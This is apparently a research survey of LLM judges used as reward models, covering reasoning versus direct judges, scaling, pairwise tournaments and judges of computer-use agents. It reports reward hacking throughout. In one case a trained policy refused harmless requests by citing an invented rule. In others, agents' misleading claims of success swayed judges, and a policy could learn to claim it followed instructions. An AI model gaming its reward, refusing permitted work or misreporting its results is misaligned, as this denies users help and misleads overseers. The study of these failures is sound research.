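No cutoff on agreement separates the judges that worked from those that didn't. The 4B judge trained with both stages agreed with the reference less often than the 14B direct judge did. It beat the 4B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone by less than a point. A developer choosing by agreement, shown in the middle column, would have picked the direct judge with rubrics. Agreement on a fixed set apparently does little to predict how a judge will score answers that only a policy in training would write.

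The rubrics may have failed because the reference generated them from the prompt alone. A rubric can list what a good answer contains, but not every way a bad answer could earn a high score. The reference's chains of thought are about particular answers, so a judge can learn from them how to check an answer.

A judge that imitates the reference's reasoning may also learn its mistakes along with its skills, so a policy that scores well with one would also score well with the other. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true. The two-stage judges also had more training, though the small differences in agreement suggest that this was not the main factor.

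Using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without training it for that role did not work well. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, but the policies' scores from the reference showed only limited improvement.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking in creative writing. This may be partly because its reasoning judges learned from verdicts alone, without the reference's reasoning, which matters.

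### Longer reasoning made better training judges

To vary how much the trained judges reason, the researchers ran the reference judge at low, medium and high reasoning effort and trained 8B models as judges on the chains of thought from each setting. The results so far all come from the high setting.

| Effort | Tokens per judgment | Agreement | Policies, by the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 | More severe reward hacking |
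| Medium | 200 | 85.99 | Stronger, especially from Qwen2.5 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 | Strongest on average |

Each step up in reasoning effort uses nearly five times as many tokens. The first step removes 30% of the disagreement with the reference, and the second removes 24% of what remains, so agreement was still improving at about 1,000 tokens. The policies trained on the low-effort judge also reached high scores from their own judge faster, which suggests that its errors were easier to find.

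Part of the difference could come from the data. The researchers kept only examples on which the reference made the same decision at medium or low effort as at high effort. This filter left about 165,000 examples for the medium judge but 125,000 for the low one, and it probably removed the harder cases. "Strongest" also means strongest according to the reference, which the answers had misled. The results are therefore evidence that longer reasoning makes a judge more faithful to the reference, and weaker evidence that it makes the policy better.

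The medium-effort judge and the 8B judge that never saw the reference's reasoning have the same agreement, 85.99. If this is not a copying error, they are another pair of judges that score the same on a static test but produce different policies when used for training.

The extra reasoning uses less compute than one would expect from the token counts. If an 8B judge reads 1,500 tokens, the rule of thumb gives about 25 trillion operations per judgment at low effort and 40 trillion at high effort. A 14B direct judge uses 42 trillion to read the same text. The 8B reasoning judge therefore stayed closer to the reference in training than the 14B direct judge did, for about the same number of operations. But the reasoning judge has to write its 982 tokens one after another before the policy can receive its reward, which helps explain why it needed so many machines.

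### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Other experiments from 2026 also suggest that a judge's reasoning matters beyond its verdicts. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared RRM-32B, the larger judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, with an ordinary Qwen3-14B. The two scored within a point of each other on three preference benchmarks. The researchers then used each one to reward a Qwen3-8B policy during training. Both policies earned steadily rising rewards, but on tests of science, code, instruction following and general tasks, the policy rewarded by Qwen3-14B kept improving while the performance of the one rewarded by RRM-32B collapsed.

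Lai and colleagues explain this by what they call spurious correctness:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with the wrong reasons / all right verdicts

In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on that judge could learn to write bullet points and drop the sympathy. To measure how often judges pick the right answer for the wrong reason, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair of answers and checked whether the judge's explanation covered its main points.

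| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, no training as a judge | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts only | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdict and reasons | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the 14B judge slightly more accurate but made its explanations worse. On RewardBench 2, for example, its accuracy rose from 87.9% to 88.1%, while spurious correctness rose by nine points. The same training left the 8B judge's spurious correctness roughly unchanged. Requiring correct reasons as well as a correct verdict lowered spurious correctness at both sizes, and Lai and colleagues report that policies trained with these judges also improved.

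*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports the same pattern when the judge's reasoning is compared with human reasoning. Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasoning less like people's, and adding a reward for matching human reasons reversed this. The added reward also raised accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench by an average of five points.

These results are consistent with the failure of the reasoning judges that Meta and Yale trained on verdicts alone. The evidence that spurious correctness caused the collapse is weaker, because RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in size and training. The measure also depends on Gemini, which may reject a valid reason that it didn't generate. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of the judges compared, as expected when it both writes the standard and grades against it.

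A weak judge can train a worse policy if it reasons before its verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using judges that checked each answer against a rubric. The judge wrote a critique before its verdict, wrote one afterwards, or gave only the verdict. Writing the critique afterwards produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, as graded by gpt-oss-120b. The advantage was clearest with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a poor critique can anchor the verdict that follows it.

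A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, because the model writes from left to right. The difference between that format and giving only the verdict must therefore come from the wording of the instructions or from chance. With the 3B judge, this difference was up to 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, larger than many of the other gaps in the comparison. The safest reading is that an untrained 3B judge gained nothing reliable from writing its critique first.

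In the same experiments, switching the gpt-oss-20b judge from true-or-false verdicts to scores from 0 to 10 lowered its accuracy in all four settings, but the policies trained with it did better in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses, and the finer scale produced fewer ties. Most of the gains were small, but they show another reason static accuracy can be a poor guide to a judge's value in training.

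### The cost of comparing answers in pairs

The Meta and Yale researchers also ran a smaller test with Qwen3-8B as the pairwise judges and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. Reasoning again helped on fixed answers. The trained reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 94.8% of pairs and the trained direct judge on 90.0%, so reasoning removed about half the errors.

GRPO needs a number for each answer, so the reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats:

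reward of answer i = number of other answers it beats / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group. If each pair gets one verdict, the average reward in a group is always one half, no matter how good the answers are. Training rewards therefore can't reveal progress, and the researchers tracked it by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

As before, the policy trained on the direct judge hacked it, while the policy trained on the reasoning judge scored very well according to the reference. The reasoning-judge policy also came within two points of o3 on both parts of Arena-Hard, again by giving answers that misled the judge.

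Training with the pairwise judges took roughly six times as long as with pointwise ones, which is why the researchers didn't run larger experiments. A pairwise judge compares every answer with every other, so a group of G answers needs G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, which grows roughly with the square of the group size. If a judge writes 982 tokens each time, a group of sixteen takes about 16,000 tokens with pointwise scoring and 118,000 with pairwise. The pairwise judge also has to read two answers for each comparison.

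Several papers skip most of the comparisons. *ArenaRL* (2026) calls comparing every pair intractable for large groups and uses it mainly as a standard for testing tournaments that need fewer comparisons. *Writing-Zero* (2025) picks one answer from the group at random and compares the others with it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) arranges 16 answers in a ring and compares only neighbours, which takes 16 judgments. Each answer appears once in the first position and once in the second, so position bias cancels out. But two comparisons per answer give a much rougher estimate of its quality than 15 would.

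In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write research reports, with eight reports per prompt and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. In their simplest tournament, the judge compares reports in pairs and the winners advance, so one tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons. Repeating the tournament with new pairings gives a finer ranking. For a fixed number of tournaments, the number of comparisons grows only linearly with the group size.

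| Reward | Judgments per prompt | Training time | Score after one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 hours | 38.98 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.25 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.40 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.28 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.33 |

The number of judgments explains only part of the training time. One tournament needs fewer judgments than pointwise scoring but took five times as long. The judge has to read two long reports for each judgment, and each round can start only after the previous one finishes. The policies may also have learned to write longer reports, which would slow down everything else.

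The scores are harder to interpret. Adding a fourth tournament lowered the score by six points, about as much as using three tournaments had raised it over comparing all pairs. Each result comes from a single training run, so much of these differences could be chance. In this comparison, the 72B model that supplied the rewards also graded the final reports. The Meta and Yale results make this a serious weakness, because a policy that had learned to mislead its judge would also have scored well here.

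## Judge size against policy size in online preference training

In the Meta and Yale experiment, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters from three different starting models. Their results are therefore little evidence of what happens when a policy grows relative to its judge. Raychev and colleagues (October 2026) varied the sizes of both judge and policy within one model family in a study of creative writing. They also compared direct and reasoning judges, and this time the direct judges usually produced the better policies.

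### A reference judge trained on Reddit votes

The reference judge is a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters that outputs only a verdict. Raychev and colleagues trained it on 21,000 pairs from LitBench, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote for shared prompts. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the better one. On 1,000 held-out pairs, the judge picked the higher-voted story 79% of the time.

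The reference then labelled about 22,000 pairs of human stories, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned from those labels. The direct judges learned to imitate the verdicts. The reasoning judges trained with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts but gave them no reasoning to copy. The reward also included a bonus for being right in both orders of a pair, but it doubled every correct reward in a group, so it cancelled out when GRPO divided by the standard deviation.

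Training with GRPO raised the 4B reasoning judge's agreement with the reference from 60.0% to 83.2%, while training it to imitate Qwen3-32B's chains of thought raised agreement only to 64.7%. At all five sizes, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference more often than the direct judge. Voting over 5 or 16 samples helped a little more, but Raychev and colleagues decided it wasn't worth the compute during policy training.

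### Online DPO

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. In online DPO, the current policy writes two new answers to each prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the policy updates before writing the next batch. The pairs therefore change along with the policy, which gives it a chance to find and exploit the judge's errors. If y⁺ is the story the judge prefers and y⁻ the one it rejects, the loss is

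loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole story, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen model, normally the policy before training. The bracket measures how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred story and away from the rejected one.

Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred story by 10 and lowers that of the rejected story by 10, so that the bracket is 20. In a story of 1,000 tokens, this changes the probability of each token by only about 1% on average. With β = 0.02, the value in most of the experiments, the loss is still 0.51. With β = 0.1 it is 0.13, and moving further can reduce it only a little. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point.

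When the judge gets a pair wrong, the two stories swap places in the formula and the update favours the worse one. Raychev and colleagues point out that the effect depends on the pair. A mistake about two nearly identical stories hardly changes the policy, but one the judge repeats on every story of a certain style pushes the policy in the same direction each time. Static accuracy gives all these mistakes equal weight.

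The judge compared each pair in both orders, and training excluded pairs on which its verdicts contradicted each other. Two judges can therefore also differ in which pairs are used for training.

Training ran for about 460 steps. Every 10 steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the reference compared stories from different policies and stages of training. Raychev and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

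### More accurate judges, worse policies

For each judge size, the table gives the peak rating of the policy trained on the direct judge minus the peak rating of the policy trained on the reasoning judge. All ratings come from the reference.

| Policy | Judge | Direct minus reasoning, peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
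| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval lies entirely above zero. The average gap of 126 points corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons.

The intervals are too narrow because they come from resampling the stored comparisons, with only one training run per setting, and so leave out variation between runs. Ratings also fluctuate within a run. In a separate comparison, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 within ten steps while another's fell from 577 to 501. A peak is the highest of about 47 such readings, so it partly reflects luck. Averaging each run's five best readings should reduce this problem, and direct judges still led in the same number of settings, by 107 points on average.

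Policies trained on reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for policies trained on direct judges. When both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters, the reference's rating of the reasoning judge's policy fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the judge's own rating rose from 1808 to 1972. The two scales aren't comparable, but ratings moving in opposite directions are the usual sign of reward hacking.

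A policy trained with an off-the-shelf 4B judge peaked at 542 when the judge reasoned and 476 when it did not. Training the judge raised these peaks to 803 with reasoning and 961 without it. The judge that did not reason therefore gained more from training, even though it ended up less accurate on the test.

Raychev and colleagues also trained policies using seven checkpoints saved during the 4B reasoning judge's training. The judge's accuracy rose steadily from 59.7% to 82.3%, but the checkpoint at 79.2% trained a better policy than the final one. This again compares single runs, so the difference may be due to chance. If the effect is real, the last 50 steps made the judge better at judging human stories but worse at judging the policy's.

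One possible reason is that GRPO rewarded the judge's verdicts without checking its reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models rarely reached the right answer to a math problem through invalid reasoning, but often picked the better of two answers with a flawed critique. This is unsurprising, since a random guess between two answers is right half the time. A judge trained on verdicts alone can therefore learn reasoning that happens to suit the training pairs but may fail once the policy's stories look different. Raychev and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis.

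### What a larger judge or policy adds

The next table shows the average of each run's five best ratings for the settings with the largest models. The figure for the 4B reasoning judge with the 4B policy is approximate because it comes from subtracting the published gap from the direct judge's rating.

| Policy | Judge | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | about 1326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
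| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

For the 4B policy, the 14B direct judge was the best judge tested, so making the judge more than three times as large as the policy helped. Among reasoning judges, the 8B one did slightly better than the 14B one.

A 14B judge that answers directly can use about as much compute as an 8B judge that reasons at length, as in the Meta and Yale experiment.

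Raychev and colleagues fitted the five-best averages with a formula in which the rating rises by a constant amount each time the judge or policy doubles in size.

| Elo points per doubling | Direct judges | Reasoning judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge size | 136 | 116 |
| Policy size | 176 | 119 |

By this fit, doubling the size of a direct judge produces a policy that beats the old one about 69% of the time, compared with about 73% for doubling the size of the policy.

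The formula explains 95% of the variation among the runs, but that is less impressive than it sounds because the formula is two separate fits, one for each type of judge, each with three coefficients and eight runs. Policy size varied only with the 4B judge, and judge size only with the 4B policy, so no run paired a 14B judge with an 8B policy. Even within the data, the formula predicts that moving from the 8B to the 14B reasoning judge should add 93 points, but the rating fell by 51.

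The formula is even less reliable beyond the tested sizes. A judge can at best match every verdict of the 32B reference, so the gains from a larger judge should eventually level off. Raychev and colleagues call the fits descriptive and don't offer them as predictions.

The results also don't give a general rule for dividing parameters between judge and policy. With 12 billion parameters in total, an 8B policy with a 4B direct judge did better than a 4B policy with an 8B direct judge. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy with the 8B judge did better. Equal parameter totals also don't mean equal compute, because the policy and the judge process different numbers of tokens.

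### Larger policies peaked earlier

The 4B reasoning judge was useful for less time when the policy was larger. By the reference's ratings, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy near step 320, and the 8B policy near step 130. The 8B policy still reached the highest peak. Training it for the full run would have lost much of the gain, and a developer might not have noticed the loss from the judge's own scores.

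The 4B policy peaked later with larger reasoning judges, at step 460 with the 8B judge and step 440 with the 14B judge, both close to the end of the run. The 8B policy also improved for longer with a direct judge, peaking at step 450 with the 4B direct judge. The early peak therefore came from the combination of a strong policy and a small reasoning judge. A single run at each policy size can't establish how the peak depends on the policy and the judge.

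This result may still be consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same divergence from their starting point, because Raychev and colleagues counted steps, and a larger policy may move further with each one. Their divergence records can't settle the question, because earlier software had smoothed some of them and nobody could fully reconstruct how it processed the rest.

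The value of β also mattered. In runs with a direct judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from about 378 to 1122, although β = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The best value was the smallest one tested, so the optimum may be lower still. Raychev and colleagues compared direct and reasoning judges only at β = 0.02, and the gap between them could differ at a lower β, which lets the policy move further.

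### How much depends on the reference

The direct judges learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so differences between them may not come from reasoning alone. The study covers only one kind of writing and one model family. The tests of the reference, the training judges and the policies all drew on the same 1,000 Reddit pairs, so they aren't independent checks.

The result on judge size also depends on the reference. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, such experiments generally use a reference much larger than the training judges, to imitate human preferences that no judge can fully learn. Here the reference is Qwen3-32B, and the largest judge belongs to the same family and has almost half as many parameters. Some of that judge's advantage may come from its resemblance to the reference, which would not help it predict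 what human readers like.

The stories give reason for doubt. With a 4B policy and a 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The reference compares two stories at a time, so it can't penalise this repetition across the whole set, though a reader who saw several of the stories would notice it at once.

Raychev and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from policies trained with the two types of judge, using the checkpoints that the reference had rated highest. It preferred the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%. The direct judge's policy won 17 of 40 comparisons when the judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, and it does not settle which policy writes better stories.

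It is more informative about the size of the gap. The reference's ratings imply that the direct judge should have won about 69% of the comparisons at 4B and 82% at 14B, or roughly 60 of the 80 overall. The top of the interval is well below that. Picking each policy's best-rated checkpoint probably exaggerated the gap somewhat, and the second judge used different instructions. Still, the second judge apparently found much less difference between the policies than the reference did, even though it too is a Qwen3 model that gives its verdict without reasoning.

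### Why the two training studies disagree

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, reasoning judges trained better policies than direct judges did, according to the reference's ratings. Raychev and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The two studies used different training algorithms, tasks and lengths of training, and any of these could contribute to the difference. Pairwise scoring is unlikely to explain it, because Liu and colleagues also tried pairwise judges and got the same result.

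In each study, the winning judges were of the same type as the reference. Reasoning judges won in the Meta and Yale study, where the reference reasons before it scores, and direct judges won in the creative-writing study, where the reference gives only a verdict.

Matching the reference's format isn't enough, though, because policies also hacked the Meta and Yale reasoning judges that had no access to the reference's reasoning. The reasoning judges in the creative-writing study had no reference reasoning to work from either, because their reference didn't produce any. They did worse than direct judges in most settings, though the 8B reasoning judge came close.

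In both studies, the successful judges had learned by imitation to produce everything the reference produced, which was only a verdict for a direct reference but included the chain of thought for a reasoning reference. Such a judge may share the reference's preferences and systematic errors as well as its skill. If so, each study shows which type of judge best copies its reference rather than which type is better.

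The evidence for shared preferences is stronger in the Meta and Yale study, because people read the answers. The top-scoring policy refused harmless requests and cited an invented rule against them, so the reference's high scores were plainly wrong. Nobody has read the creative-writing results in the same way, so shared preferences are a plausible but untested explanation there.

A direct test would need two references made from the same 32B model and the same Reddit votes, one that reasons and one that doesn't. Each would label the same pairs for a new set of direct and reasoning judges. The reasoning reference's chains of thought would also be available to copy. Both references and human readers would then compare the resulting policies. If shared preferences explain the results, the winning type of judge should change with the reference. If one type wins under both references and with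 the readers, it is probably better for this task.

Part of this would need no new training. Raychev and colleagues saved stories from each policy throughout training, so another developer's reasoning judge or a group of readers could compare them. As a narrower check, they suggest comparing the reference with the original Qwen3-32B on human stories and on stories from early and late in training. If the two agree more as the stories become less like Reddit's, the reference is reverting to the preferences it had before it was trained on votes. The direct judges may do the same. But Raychev and colleagues note that this check alone wouldn't show whether the later stories are worse.

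### Static accuracy as a guide to training results

Researchers doubted static accuracy before reasoning judges appeared. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trained, and found that the result depended on how accuracy was measured. Most later studies also found a weak link.

| Study | What it compared | Correlation with results |
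|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Accuracy on the training prompts, 13 reward models | Below 0.4 for training, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy on three benchmarks, a handful of generative judges | 0.22 to 0.38 for training |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Accuracy at predicting individual users' preferences | 0.26 for best-of-N, 0.37 for training |

The figures from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) are for the best of the three benchmarks it compared, and the other two had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The published values are consistent with a ranking of only about six reward models, so none of them is clearly different from zero. Malik and colleagues' benchmark predicted best-of-N selection much better than training results, and they found the same gap with other benchmarks. They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to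 their own base model and prompts, instead of using the finished model.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a mathematical account of why accuracy predicts so little. In their simplest model, the answers are unrelated to each other, and each answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, grows at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

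Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 19% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is about −0.64, so the excellent answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.27, about 17 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time and can keep doing so for a very long time. A less accurate judge that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 trains the policy faster, because the mediocre answer's logit starts to fall and the excellent answer takes over.

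The formula also shows which judge errors do little harm. If the policy is very unlikely to produce an answer, the reward for that answer hardly affects training. If the judge scores an answer below the policy's average, the exact score usually matters little. A fixed test counts these errors like any others. The theory applies to policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, not directly to online DPO, and it assumes a much simpler policy than a language model.

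To test the idea, Shang and colleagues trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters on each of 13 reward models, with another reward model as the reference. They also devised a variant of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every worse answer scores below the policy's average. This variant usually predicted the training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to generate didn't reliably help.

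The spread of a judge's scores also affects training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) showed that a reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them correctly. The same judge can therefore train one policy well and another poorly, and no single benchmark score can capture this difference.

How often a reasoning judge is right for the right reasons may predict the quality of the trained policy better than the judge's plain accuracy does. Lai and colleagues found that this measure correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96. Their results for an 8B judge show why plain accuracy did so much worse.

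| 8B judge | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 82.7% | 58.1 |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 89.2% | 57.6 |
| Rewarded for verdict and reasons | 89.8% | 59.7 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the judge 6.5 points more accurate but didn't improve the policy it trained. Requiring good reasons as well hardly changed the judge's accuracy, but the policy improved by two points. The correlations above 0.9 are probably too high, since they rest on very few judges, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to do well on this measure. The biggest gains were on conversation tests such as Arena-Hard, where the grader is also a language model.

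*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini have similar accuracy as judges, but o3-mini's reasons matched those of human experts only about half as often as o3's did. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters. Both models chose the right answer, but o3 checked the length of each advertisement, while o3-mini credited the answer for describing itself as under 100 characters. A policy trained with o3-mini as its judge could learn to claim that it had followed instructions, whether or not it had. When the researchers trained a judge on human reasons as well as verdicts and used it as the reward, the policy improved by 7% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing questions. Reasoning judges can therefore be useful in creative writing, at least when another language model scores the results.

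The kind of error a verifier makes can matter even when a program can compute the exact reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) weakened the verifier in such a setting in seven ways, for instance by checking only the final outcome, using outdated rules, or replacing the program with a language-model judge. Errors that didn't change the ranking of answers did no harm, and the language-model judge's errors were of this kind. The tasks were easy, which limits how far this result extends to a judge that can't reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

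## Evidence at frontier scale: judging computer-use agents and developers' own reports

The two studies that trained policies on both direct and reasoning judges used reward judges with at most 14 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, and developers now use them to judge agents that operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how accurately strong models judge these agents. Both use fixed recordings, so they can't show whether the judges would keep pace with better agents. Developers' reports on their own training give some evidence on that.

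### Twenty-seven judges and 1,019 recordings

For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families as they worked on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu Linux. Each recording has up to 100 steps, and each step includes a screenshot, the agent's written reasoning and its action. Three people independently labelled every recording as a success or a failure. They disagreed on about a quarter of the recordings, and two senior reviewers decided those. Of the 1,019 recordings that remained, 440 were successes and 579 were failures.

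Each of 27 models then judged every recording from the full text and the last five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 89.7% of its verdicts correct, and GPT-5.5 scored 89.5%. Sun and colleagues also selected 284 hard recordings, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on, and the average judge scored 52% on these.

| Judge | All recordings | Hard recordings | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught |
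|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 31.4% | 97.7% | 2.5% |

About 70% of the hard recordings are failures, so a judge that rejected everything would score as well as Claude Opus 4.8. Balanced accuracy, the average of the last two columns, is a fairer measure. Opus scores 69.7% on it, and the judge that rejects everything scores 50%.

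Sun and colleagues chose the hard set for its difficulty, so results on it are a poor guide to ordinary use. They may be a better guide to training, where a policy is rewarded for any failure that the judge marks as a success.

Larger models were usually better judges. GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 scored 82.3%, 86.1% and 87.4% on the full set. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 397-billion-parameter model scored highest at 85.8%, but the 122B model scored 79.6%, lower than the 27B model's 82.0%.

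### Why judges accept failed runs

In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a run that had stopped short of its goal. This was the most common error for every judge. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. One task required the agent to run a particular command. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's own account misled judges.

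Sun and colleagues attribute this leniency to the text. When they removed the agent's reasoning and actions, leaving only the screenshots, the judge's accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Showing the judge different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. But removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points, so most of the text's value came from the record of actions, which is legitimate evidence. The test shows that judges depend on the text, but not how often an agent's claim of success fools them.

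If such claims do sway the judge, a policy could raise its reward by claiming success more convincingly, without finishing more tasks. Sun and colleagues didn't train an agent on any of these judges, so their results don't show how quickly a policy would learn to do this.

### More reasoning, repeated runs and votes

Sun and colleagues also ran five of the judges with more reasoning than before.

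| Judge | Change in reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Off to on | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Between two settings | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Extra high to maximum | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Extra high to maximum | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium to extra high | 1.4 |

They conclude that extra reasoning helps weak judges and does almost nothing for the best ones. Opus judged only about four more of the 1,019 recordings correctly. However, the weakest judge went from no reasoning to some, while the two Claude models already reasoned at length and were only allowed to reason for longer. The table therefore can't show how much worse a frontier judge would do without any reasoning. GPT-5.5's gain also looks larger as a share of its errors, since extra reasoning removed about one in eight, roughly the same share as for Qwen3-VL-8B.

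Running the same judge twice on the same recording, with random sampling, changed 6 to 9% of the verdicts. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so these changes hardly matter for ranking agents. They matter more in training, because each verdict is the reward for one run. If an agent fails all 16 attempts at a task and the judge accepts one by chance, GRPO gives that attempt an adjusted value of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a failed attempt.

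Voting across different judges helped very little. A majority vote of the top three was about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge and cost several times as much. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time, so the small gain is evidence that strong judges from different developers make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues also point to the judges' agreement with one another, a kappa of about 0.71. This is weaker evidence, and weak by itself, because two judges that are each right 90% of the time and err independently would already reach about 0.64.

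At least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict on 99% of the recordings, but even inaccurate judges can reach a figure that high if they make opposite errors. A judge that accepted every run and one that rejected every run would together reach 100%. Qwen3-VL-30B accepts 99.8% of successful runs and GPT-5.2 catches 92.2% of failed ones, so at least one of them must be right on at least 95% of the recordings, although their own accuracies are only 69.4% and 83.9%. Getting close to 99% by combining the judges would require knowing which judge to believe on each recording, and a simple vote doesn't provide that information.

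### Small judges trained on the verdicts of large ones

Strong judges are also expensive. Judging the 1,019 recordings once costs $45 with GPT-5.5 and either $86 or $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 (Sun and colleagues give both figures). A modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task needs 51,200 verdicts. At these prices, the verdicts would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $4,000 with Opus.

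Sun and colleagues therefore trained two cheaper judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, from Qwen3.5 models. They collected more than 320,000 verdicts from strong judges on other recordings and kept only the recordings on which the judges nearly all agreed. They first trained the small models to imitate the strong judges' explanations and verdicts on about 97,000 examples. They then trained them briefly with GRPO on about 3,100 harder examples, mostly failures that the partly trained 9B judge accepted by default but sometimes caught when sampled again.

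| Judge | All recordings | Hard recordings | Hard failures caught | Hard, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 76.7% | 39.4% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 82.2% | 51.1% | 36.9% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 62.7% | 60.1% | 64.3% |

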